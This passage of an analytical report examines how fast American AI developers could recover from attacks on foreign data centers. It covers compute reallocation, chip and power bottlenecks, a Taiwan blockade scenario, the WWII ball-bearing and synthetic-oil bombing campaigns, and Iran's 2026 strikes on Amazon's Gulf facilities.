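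Software can then send customers' requests to the surviving sites. These have some slack, because a company that serves the public needs enough machines for the busiest hour of the day. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. According to CNAS, in March 2026 Anthropic tightened usage limits on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time but left its weekly limits unchanged, which suggests that the shortage is worst at particular times. Those hours are afternoon in Europe but late evening in Singapore, so much of Asia's daytime traffic could move to American machines when they are less busy. This could still displace some research, which developers can run on spare machines at night.

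Once a developer has no spare compute left, it has to reduce its use of compute, for example by delaying experiments, shortening free users' sessions, offering a smaller model or raising prices. Developers already make these choices all the time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the allocation of compute as the subject of the company's most intense internal conversations. After an attack, developers would face the same choices with less compute to allocate.

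Over the following weeks and months, companies can also change their contracts. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, whose roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents equalled almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In Norway, OpenAI now plans to lease capacity through Microsoft at the site where its own deal fell through, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. None of these companies was responding to an attack, but their deals show that large blocks of compute can move from one company to another without new construction.

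### How much other work there is to displace

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that the five leading American developers used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The argument that there is a large reserve of compute depends on this estimate.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that the company had disclosed. It estimated xAI's from what is known about the Colossus sites, and Anthropic's from its large Indiana campus and an OpenAI memo about Anthropic. Together, these three companies probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, so Epoch AI guessed that each lab got roughly half of its parent company's chips. For the world total, it had to allow for installation time. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million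 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of these were running by then, and if they take six, about 12 million.

In September Epoch AI published new estimates for each developer, and the medians add up to 6.1 million. That is 38 percent of 16 million, or 51 percent of 12 million. The 51 percent figure is somewhat too high, because slower installation would also have left Google and Meta with fewer working chips. The estimates for those two are very rough. Google DeepMind may have used between 1 million and 2.5 million.

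The remaining compute runs advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' language models, image generators, and research in fields such as biology and robotics. Not all of it is available to American developers. If American companies control half of the compute outside the United States and China, they have 81 percent of the world total. The frontier developers use 38 percent of the total, which leaves slightly more, 43 percent.

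Much of this reserve belongs to companies that also develop or host frontier models. Google can shift chips between DeepMind and its cloud business, which gets about half of Google's AI compute, although it has commitments to its cloud customers. Meta can take chips, without outside permission, from the system that selects content for Instagram users, but this would be expensive because the system supports an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year.

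The other work that developers could displace uses a shrinking share of the world's compute. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled. If all five developers' compute kept growing a third faster than the world's during 2026, they now have about half the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 percent and grow at that pace would have about 80 percent within five years, leaving little other work to displace.

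CNAS's report, also from May 2026, explains why even the present reserve offers less protection than it seems to. Chip production had replaced electricity as the main limit on new compute. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years before, although old computer hardware normally gets cheaper. Meta planned to keep some older data centers running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough. CNAS's appendix quotes executives from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta saying they are short of compute. Executives like to advertise demand for their products, so the rising rents are stronger evidence of a shortage.

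Few useful machines therefore stay idle for long, and CNAS describes the allocation of chips as zero-sum. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because the reserve consists of chips that others are already using. A developer that needs them has to outbid those users or persuade its own parent company to give up some of its chips.

Frontier developers can usually outbid other buyers for scarce compute, but they pay more for it. Google's deal with SpaceX, which started in October 2026, covers about 280,000 H100-equivalents for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. The deals may differ in length and in what they include, so the price of compute did not necessarily triple. Still, a buyer in a hurry would probably pay well over the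 2025 rate. CNAS expects well-funded AI companies to absorb higher prices, while academic researchers risk losing access.

An attack could also increase competition for chips in the United States. A cloud company that lost a foreign data center would still owe capacity to the banks and shops that had been using it, and might want to move them to chips that a frontier developer was hoping to rent. Long contracts protect the capacity a developer already has, but don't help it get more.

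### What is hard to move

A training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, so 50,000 available chips scattered over twenty cities can't replace a cluster of 50,000. The scattered chips can still handle customer requests, run small experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so a sensible developer would use them for that work and keep the big clusters for training.

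Memory is another limit, and H100-equivalents don't measure it. The hypothetical trillion-weight model needs at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, because each has 80 gigabytes of memory. It needs four of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Conversations in progress take up additional memory, and how fast a chip can read its memory often determines how fast the model writes. A data center full of older chips may therefore serve far fewer users of a large model than its rated operations per second suggest.

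Software also ties developers to particular chips. OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips through 2025, and would have to adapt and test its software before moving much work to Google or Amazon chips. Anthropic already uses all three kinds, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 makes up about half of Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic could therefore seek replacement chips from more suppliers, though software tuned for one kind of chip still needs work to run well on another.

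Developers don't control all the chips that run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude or to OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, and the developer may be unable to switch those machines to research. Counting or omitting them changes the estimates of a developer's compute by 10 to 25 percent. If an attack destroyed machines abroad that the developer couldn't use for research, the cloud company's customers would lose service, but the developer would lose no research capacity.

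Data law is the firmest limit on moving customers to other sites. If the only permitted site in a country is gone, a bank there may have to wait, change its contract or get an exemption from its regulator. This is bad for the bank and for the developer's revenue, but it protects research, because requests that can't legally leave the country don't take up chips in Texas that research could use.

### A developer that loses 15 percent

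Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents, 15 percent of them abroad, and loses all the foreign ones at once. That share is above the best guess for American companies as a whole, but it isn't extreme. CNAS says that most chip exports involve American firms building data centers abroad, and if those firms control 70 percent of the compute outside the United States and China, about 15 percent of their total is abroad. Suppose also that the developer uses half its compute for research and training and half to serve customers, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025.

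If the developer spreads the loss evenly, both halves shrink from 500,000 chips to 425,000. Researchers can run 15 percent fewer experiments of a given size. A training run that would have taken 90 days takes 106 with 15 percent fewer chips, though a developer has little reason to slow its most important run just to spread the loss evenly.

If the developer protects research and training, they keep their 500,000 H100-equivalents and customers are left with 350,000, a 30 percent cut that they would certainly notice. The developer could bring customers back up to 450,000 by renting another 100,000, which would cost about $330 million a month at the price Google is paying SpaceX.

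| Response to the loss | Research and training (H100e) | Customers (H100e) | Cut in research and training | Cut for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 500,000 | 500,000 | – | – |
| Spread evenly | 425,000 | 425,000 | 15% | 15% |
| Protect research and training | 500,000 | 350,000 | 0% | 30% |
| Protect them and rent 100,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 0% | 10% |

A 30 percent cut in capacity could reduce revenue by less than 30 percent, because the developer would restrict free users before it turned away large companies. OpenAI could do this more easily than Anthropic, because many of its hundreds of millions of users have free access, while Anthropic mostly sells paid subscriptions and business services. Some of the shortfall would also occur only at the busiest hours.

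The result depends more on how the developer divides its compute. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If a developer with a million H100-equivalents gives customers only a third of them, protecting research means cutting customers' compute by 45 percent. The same problem arises if some of the "customer" half is really used for research. If 100,000 of those chips run coding agents or generate training data, customers start with only 400,000 and drop to 250,000, a cut of 38 percent. As AI does more of the research, a developer has less outside work that it can cut.

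The example also assumes that other chips are available to rent, which is more likely if only one developer has been hit. In the extreme case, American companies would lose all their compute abroad, and all of it would have been doing frontier work. That loss would be about 9 percent of world compute if they control half of the capacity outside the United States and China. To replace it, developers would have to take over about a fifth of the American-controlled chips that were doing other work at the end of 2025. If the developers' share of world compute has since grown to half, they would need nearly 30 percent of the chips doing other work. Rents would rise steeply long before developers had taken over that many chips, and universities and start-ups without long contracts would lose theirs first.

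## How long replacing destroyed chips and data centers would take

When a developer moves urgent work to surviving sites, someone else goes without chips until replacements arrive. Premise 4 is that replacement would be slow. If Taiwan kept shipping chips and American companies had powered buildings to put them in, they could probably replace even a large loss of chips abroad within about a year. If a war stopped those shipments, full replacement would take several years.

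A company that loses a data center needs new chips and a building with enough power, and it can look for both at once. Once it has both, it can install and test the machines.

### Getting the chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes the logic dies for nearly all advanced AI chips and does most of the packaging that joins them to the memory. The HBM comes from South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and from the American company Micron.

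Production takes months even without a queue. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, says it can take up to 26 weeks to turn a blank wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips) into a finished chip. A buyer doesn't have to wait for a new wafer, though, because factories already hold chips at every stage of production. For example, Epoch AI notes that at the end of September 2025, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had finished logic but still needed memory and packaging.

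The scarcest component has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a shortage of HBM. By the second half of 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were using nearly all of the world's HBM and 80 to 85 percent of the packaging, but only about 11 percent of the most advanced logic wafers. In an emergency, AI companies can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they can get little more HBM this way because other buyers use so little of it.

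Logic chips have since become scarce too. CNAS reports that TSMC has run its 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest AI chips, near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and booked all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory before construction started. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, so manufacturers could not respond to an attack by adding one. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

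Memory makers could still produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory. American companies may have roughly 3 million H100-equivalents abroad. Nvidia's B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s and carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so replacing them all with B300s would take 1.2 million chips and about 350 million gigabytes of HBM. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the order would displace some 1.2 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 150 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. That number is large but possible, since analysts already expected the memory shortage to shrink the phone market by 13 percent in 2026. Equipment is the harder limit, because stacking HBM takes specialised machines that an ordinary memory line doesn't have.

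### Why output matters more than the waiting list

A destroyed data center's chips could be replaced in less than a year even if the waiting list for chips is a year long. The list only determines who gets the next chips. The number available depends on factory output, which is now very large compared with the number of chips at any foreign site.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of world output. Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two thirds of them during that year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the growth was steady, companies bought about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and about 9 million, or nearly 100,000 a day, in the third quarter of 2026.

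If chips take three months to install, about 33 million H100-equivalents were running by the end of September 2026. The other countries' 18 percent would then be 6 million, of which American companies probably control half, or 3 million.

| Hypothetical loss | H100-equivalents | Time the world's factories need to make as much |
|---|---|---|
| A 200-megawatt site | 250,000 | 3 days |
| A site as large as the world's largest | 1.5 million | 15 days |
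| All US-controlled compute abroad (half of "other countries") | 3 million | 1 month |
| All US-controlled compute abroad (upper limit) | 6 million | 2 months |

The 9 million is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that even its direct estimates for individual chips could typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. If the total is too high by that factor, the one month in the table becomes six weeks. A separate figure suggests the total is about right. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the compute of the quarter before. That is two thirds of the compute American companies probably have in all foreign countries combined.

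New chips are also faster than the ones they would replace, and they have more and faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that, because of this better memory, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated compute grew only 2.6-fold. A company that replaced its lost chips with the same number of H100-equivalents in new ones could therefore run more agents than before.

Other buyers have already claimed almost everything the factories make, so these comparisons don't mean that a company could refill a destroyed site in three days. An important buyer can get chips sooner, but only by taking ones meant for someone else. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of its H200 chips to China, Nvidia shifted its production slots at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had placed firm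 orders. This gave American buyers production capacity that had been meant for Chinese buyers.

Even rich and important customers can't always get more capacity from TSMC. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more and got none, and Google reportedly missed its 2026 production targets because it had not reserved enough. TSMC also keeps some capacity for old and reliable customers such as Apple, even when they pay less. A developer that had lost a data center would probably do better to ask Nvidia for finished chips promised to another customer, or to ask a cloud company for computing capacity. The US government could also help by using the Defense Production Act to make American suppliers fill certain orders first, but it has no such power over a factory in Taiwan.

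When an American frontier developer takes another buyer's place in the queue for chips, frontier research recovers sooner if that buyer is foreign or an advertising company. If the buyer is another American frontier developer, the delay moves to that company, and American AI as a whole has no more chips than before.

A growing developer also has more chips on the way. OpenAI added an average of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents a month in 2025. At that pace, its ordinary deliveries would make up for the loss of a 200-megawatt site in about two and a half months. OpenAI would then have as much compute as before the loss, but less than it had planned, because it had counted on having both the old chips and the new ones.

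### Finding a building with power

The time a building takes depends on whether the company repairs a damaged one, fills one that is already standing, or starts from nothing.

Repair can be quick if the structure, power supply and cooling mostly survive, though engineers still have to replace ruined servers and check the rest for damage from fire, water and dust. Amazon's Gulf facilities are the main wartime example, but Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) describes them as non-AI data centers. Even if a site can be repaired, a company may not want to put scarce new chips within range of the same enemy.

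If a building with power is available elsewhere, a determined company can fill it with chips in a few months. xAI says it built its first Colossus data center, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days and doubled the number of chips in another 92. It used a disused factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. It also had the chips it needed, which a company recovering from an attack might lack.

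Replacing the 3 million H100-equivalents that American companies may have abroad would take about 2.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the Abilene site's ratio of compute to power, which is more than two of the largest campuses. At the same ratio, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 need about 7 gigawatts. The industry has to find that power anyway, and replacing everything abroad would increase that one quarter's requirement by about a third.

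If chips are scarcer than power, some of this space sits empty until its chips arrive, so losing a building abroad adds little delay. If power is scarcer, a company with replacement chips has nowhere to put them unless it removes older ones. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it didn't have enough powered buildings. By early 2026, OpenAI's executives were telling CNAS's sources that chips had replaced power as their limit. The shortage differs between companies, so one may be able to lend space to another.

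Building from nothing is much slower. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a data center starts operating 22 to 42 months after approval, depending on the country. The longest wait is often for a grid connection, followed by equipment. The average wait for a large power transformer, which converts the grid's high voltage to a lower one, was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Companies that want to generate their own power face a similar wait for gas turbines.

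A large site also needs thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other builders, and those working on one site aren't available for another. The shortage of workers is worse in the Gulf. Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who lists a limited local workforce among the Emirates' disadvantages.

Big companies always have sites at various stages of construction, so after losing a data center abroad, they could bring forward the next phase of an American site or equip it with transformers meant for a later project. Epoch AI suggests that the United States might eventually absorb data centers that war or high energy prices drive out of Europe and Asia. It adds that having fewer places to build would probably still slow construction somewhat, since good sites with grid connections are limited.

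### Installing and testing

Once the chips and the hall are ready, technicians bolt the racks in place and connect power, coolant and many thousands of network cables. They then run test programs to find bad chips, leaks and loose connections. Epoch AI allows three to six months between a chip's sale and its first use. That fits the Abilene site, which took about six months to get 100,000 chips running.

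Testing matters most for large training runs, in which one faulty part can stop thousands of chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A new cluster usually has more faults than one that has run for a while. Testing matters less for serving customers, because each request needs only a few chips, and a company can start using the first racks while technicians are still wiring the last ones.

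A developer with priority for chips and a data hall ready could replace a 200-megawatt site in roughly four to eight months, with a month or two to secure the chips and three to six to install them. Replacing all foreign-hosted compute would take longer. If companies had to spread the purchases over two quarters, they would need about a sixth of world output during that time, and the last chips would start working nine months to a year after the loss. Few companies would choose to construct a new building from scratch, which would take two years or more.

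### If Taiwan stops shipping

All of this assumes the factories keep working. The Gulf war was a mild test of that assumption. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz at the start of the war cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas, much of which arrives by ship.

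Epoch AI predicted in April 2026 that neither shortage would stop AI chip production, because chipmakers can outbid almost anyone. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, under 3 percent of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its fabs. TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters, which fits the prediction.

If Taiwan were blockaded or at war, buyers couldn't get replacement chips off the island at any price. Chmura, an economic consultancy, found that 94 percent of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, came from Taiwan as of January 2026. Switching to chips designed by Google, Amazon or other companies wouldn't solve the problem, because TSMC makes those too, as Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) points out. There is also no reserve of chips to draw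 on, whereas governments do stockpile oil, a contrast drawn in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot*.

South Korea would still make most of the world's HBM. Samsung can also make advanced logic chips there, but redesigning a chip made for TSMC's process so that another manufacturer can produce it is a substantial job that commonly takes a year or more. Micron, the third HBM supplier, is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so a blockade would hurt it as well.

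The United States could make more logic than its small share of world production suggests. TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes 4-nanometer chips, the generation of Nvidia's Blackwell. When TSMC announced the fab in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size, and a Blackwell chip uses two, so if five in six dies work, each wafer yields enough for about 25 chips. Running at the planned capacity and serving no other customers, the fab could supply the logic for half a million chips a month, or about 3.8 million H100-equivalents a quarter. That is about 40 percent of estimated world output in the third quarter of 2026.

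But logic chips are useless until they are packaged. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, says its Arizona plant will start production in early 2028. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, but they use a different method, so chip designers would have to adapt their products and test them again. For the first year or so of a blockade, packaging would probably limit American production of frontier chips to a small fraction of what the Arizona fab could support. The fraction is hard to estimate because nobody has tried to run the supply chain this way.

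A war with China would make replacement even harder. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips. Even a 5 percent share matters if it includes something a fab can't run without. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for the American chip industry, and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers approved in advance. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* used a simulated crisis with American officials and chip-using companies, and found generally no good short-term options for responding to a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply.

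If the supply of new chips stopped, world compute would keep growing for a few months as companies installed the chips they had already received. After that, companies could not replace destroyed chips. Losing 3 million H100-equivalents, normally a month of output, would leave American companies with about 11 percent less compute until other factories could make up the difference, and new fabs take two to four years. Spare parts would also run short, so ordinary failures would reduce the total further. Premise 4 is true in this situation.

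An attacker that could cut off Taiwan would have less reason to attack data centers. If American companies receive 78 percent of new chips, as they did in early 2026, a blockade would deprive them of about 7 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Within six weeks, they would have lost as much compute as they probably have abroad, and the loss would keep growing. A delay to the next AI model would be a small part of the damage from a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that such a war between the United States and China would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

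### How exposed China is

A Taiwan war would also cut China off from chips. Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, based on how much of each country's final spending goes to chipmakers. The amount is $15.20 of every $1,000 in China and $5.70 in the United States (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Carey used input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other. Such tables let researchers trace the price of a car back through the maker of its electronics to the company that made the chips.

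The estimate is weak evidence of who would lose more in AI. It covers all semiconductors, from washing machine controllers to Nvidia B300s. Its latest data are for 2022, before American companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centers, so the American figure has probably risen. Some of China's $15.20 also goes to Chinese chipmakers, which could keep selling in China during a blockade, though they might lose access to foreign materials and machines.

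A chip's share of a product's price is also a poor guide to how much damage a shortage does. In 2021, cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished in factories because they lacked chips worth a few dollars, and CNAS cites an estimate that the car industry lost $210 billion that year. Carey's ratio is evidence that the Chinese economy as a whole has more at stake in the chip supply, which gives Beijing a reason not to interrupt it, but that doesn't make American AI chips any easier to replace.

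### German ball bearings and synthetic oil

Attackers have tried before to cripple an opponent by destroying something it supposedly could not replace. In 1943 American planners targeted German ball bearings, because nearly every aircraft, tank and truck needed them and about half of German output came from one town, Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's 1945 study of the air war, found that the town's production fell to 35 percent of its earlier level after the first raid, in August 1943. A second raid in October did severe damage, but the Americans lost about 60 bombers and did not return for four months.

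Germany used the time to redesign equipment so that it needed fewer or simpler bearings, and drew on large stocks, while a commissioner with special powers spread production across other sites. Many machine tools had survived under the wrecked roofs. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its earlier level, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that continued attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. He may have been right, but the attacks did not continue at the necessary pace.

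The campaign's planners had looked for a product that the German economy could not do without. In a 1962 article on target selection, the economist Mancur Olson argued that they should have asked how much Germany would lose by doing without the quantity they could destroy. An economy can't work without any bearings, but it can usually manage with fewer by giving up the least important uses and spending more on substitutes.

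Olson's distinction applies to foreign-hosted compute, because a developer that loses a tenth of its chips can reassign others from less important work. Nobody stockpiles AI chips as Germany stockpiled bearings, so replacements would come from other users' machines and from new production.

The campaign against synthetic oil, which began in May 1944, went very differently. Germany made much of its fuel from coal in a small number of large plants. According to the Survey, these plants produced an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks, but only 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Aircraft had no substitute for this gasoline, and because they burned it, Germany needed new supplies every week.

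The bombers also returned repeatedly. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, and plants repeatedly restarted within weeks. Leuna, the largest plant, was attacked 22 times over about a year, during which its production averaged 9 percent of capacity.

Chips keep working for years, whereas the fuel from the oil plants was gone once aircraft burned it. This difference favors the defender, because the American stock of chips outside the attacker's reach would keep its full capacity. To keep that stock from growing, an attacker would have to stop new chips from arriving, as a blockade of Taiwan would. To keep only the foreign part out of action, it would have to strike again whenever companies rebuilt, and they could avoid further strikes by installing their next chips in the United States.

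## What Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers showed

Iran's attack on three Amazon data centers in March 2026 is the closest thing to a real test of the argument. More than six months later, Amazon had not restored them and had given up on recovering some of the data. But most customers had moved their work elsewhere, and there is no report that the attack delayed an American frontier model.

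### What the strikes damaged

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. On the afternoon of March 1, objects struck an Amazon data center in the Emirates and started a fire, and firefighters shut off the power, according to a notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, quoted by 404 Media. By the next morning, a facility in Bahrain had lost power too. AWS confirmed the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, The Stack noted. Drones had directly hit two Emirati facilities, and another had landed close enough to the Bahrain facility to damage it. Water from the firefighting added to the damage.

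AWS groups its data centers into regions, such as Bahrain or the Emirates, and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers that should keep working if a fire or power cut disables another zone. The Emirati region has three zones, and careful customers use at least two so that one can take over if the other fails. The strikes disabled two of the three at once, so these standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

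Amazon's DynamoDB database shows why losing the second zone mattered so much. It keeps copies of each record in three zones and accepts a change once two of them have stored it, so it can keep working after losing one zone but can't safely accept changes after losing two. The third Emirati zone was still running normally, but some services there had problems because they relied on the other two.

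The failures spread to companies whose services ran on AWS. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center stopped working.

In Bahrain, only one zone failed at first. AWS initially told customers to restart either in another Bahraini zone or in another region, according to notices preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Within a day, AWS was urging them to leave the Middle East. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, as W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported. In early April, the Financial Times reported that another Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations there. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's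 facility after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company, according to Yahoo! Finance's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. A second zone failed that month and the whole region went offline, so customers that had only moved to another Bahraini zone had to move again.

Epoch AI also lists Oracle data centers in the Gulf among Iran's targets, but gives no locations, dates or details of damage, so the listing adds nothing to the evidence from the Amazon strikes.

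Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military. The military does use AWS and runs Anthropic's Claude on it for some intelligence work. Kahn adds that nobody has established whether the strikes interrupted any military computing.

### How long the buildings were out

AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing:

| Date | AWS's estimate |
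|---|---|
| March 2, morning | Bahrain: many hours |
| March 2, afternoon | Bahrain: at least a day |
| March 3 | Both regions: a prolonged recovery, with no date |
| April 30 | Both regions: several months |
| September 15 | Bahrain: remaining data lost, next update in early 2027. Emirates: data in one zone lost, next update in the coming months |

A damaged facility in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to a mid-September Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). AWS then announced that some of the losses were permanent. The company could not recover anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). In Bahrain, the damage had affected several zones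 and exceeded what AWS had designed its backup systems to withstand.

AWS was still trying to restore resources in the other two Emirati zones. One of them had been working normally in early March, so its condition must have worsened later. AWS has not explained why. Another strike could be the cause, since Iran hit Amazon's Gulf sites more than once, according to Tom's Hardware, but so could the zone's reliance on its damaged neighbors.

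By September 15, the first Emirati facility had been out for 198 days. A likely reason is that engineers had to repair buildings, power and cooling in a place that Iran might strike again. Amazon can hardly have lacked the money. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, and a few weeks before the September announcement, Amazon had unveiled a $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana. The length of the outage therefore reflects Amazon's willingness to rebuild in a war zone as well as its ability to do so.

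The Amazon case suggests that a company should not count on getting a damaged site back while a war continues. This supports premise 4 for the site, but the premise is about the company's total capacity, and Amazon could add servers in Louisiana whether or not it repaired the damage in Bahrain.

### How long customers' work was interrupted

Many AWS customers restored service within days. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported early in the outage that Careem (ride-hailing and deliveries), Talabat (food delivery), the finance companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa were working again. Services were recovering by moving to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down that morning. EnterpriseAM's own website had also gone down, and its staff moved it to another AWS region and manually restored the missing data from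 copies on their computers.

AWS sped this up by working on software and buildings at the same time. It concentrated first on DynamoDB and S3, its main storage service, because many other services depend on them. Engineers changed S3 so that it could run on the remaining equipment. They also prioritized the tools customers needed to copy their data out of the region.

How long a customer's service was interrupted depended mostly on where its data was. A company with a recent copy in Frankfurt could start new servers there and direct its users to them. A company whose only copy was on an intact machine without power had to wait for AWS. Companies whose only copy was in Bahrain or the ruined Emirati zone lost their data permanently.

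AWS said in September that most customers in both regions had relocated, but it didn't say how many hadn't. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "exhausted every option" for restoring whatever remained in Bahrain. The customers who permanently lost data are probably small ones without the staff or money for remote backups, although AWS has not described them.

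To move, customers also needed a region where they could legally keep their data. AWS advised them to consider their data-residency rules when choosing a new region, which left regulated companies to work out whether they could legally leave. Such rules may have slowed Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, but the bank blamed only a regional IT disruption.

Customers also needed working network connections to copy their data out, and enough of the region's connections survived for them to do so. Kahn notes that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. If the war had also cut the region's connections, customers could not have copied their data out, even from undamaged buildings.

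### Ukraine's data in 2022

Ukraine had already moved much of its government's data out of Russia's reach. Ukrainian law required important state data to stay on servers inside the country until about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, when parliament allowed ministries to use clouds abroad. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that a Russian cruise missile hit a government data center early in the war, but that the state kept functioning because it had quickly moved its systems to data centers elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft provided some of those data centers, so it has a reason to stress their importance. That strike also casts doubt on the belief, which Kahn reports, that Iran's attack was the first deliberate air strike on data centers in a conflict.

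Amazon took part in the same evacuation. It sent rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and Ukrainian officials loaded them with population registers, land records and tax files. By the end of 2022 Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes. The devices were useful because sending that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three months. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved the work of about 3,500 servers to Amazon's cloud in less than 45 days.

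An AI model is even easier to back up, since a trillion-weight model takes up only about a ten-thousandth as much space as the data Amazon moved for Ukraine. But a model with millions of users needs thousands of scarce AI chips, while a tax register can run on ordinary servers, which are fairly easy to find. Backups would not replace the chips the developer had lost.

### No reported effect on frontier AI

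No one has reported that the strikes interrupted a training run, delayed a model's release or measurably reduced any American frontier developer's compute. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the damaged sites were not AI data centers, so there is no particular reason to think training was affected.

Anthropic, which rents much of its compute from Amazon, tightened its usage limits in March. But it was growing so fast that quarter that it would have run short of compute even without the strikes, so the tighter limits don't show that the strikes affected it.

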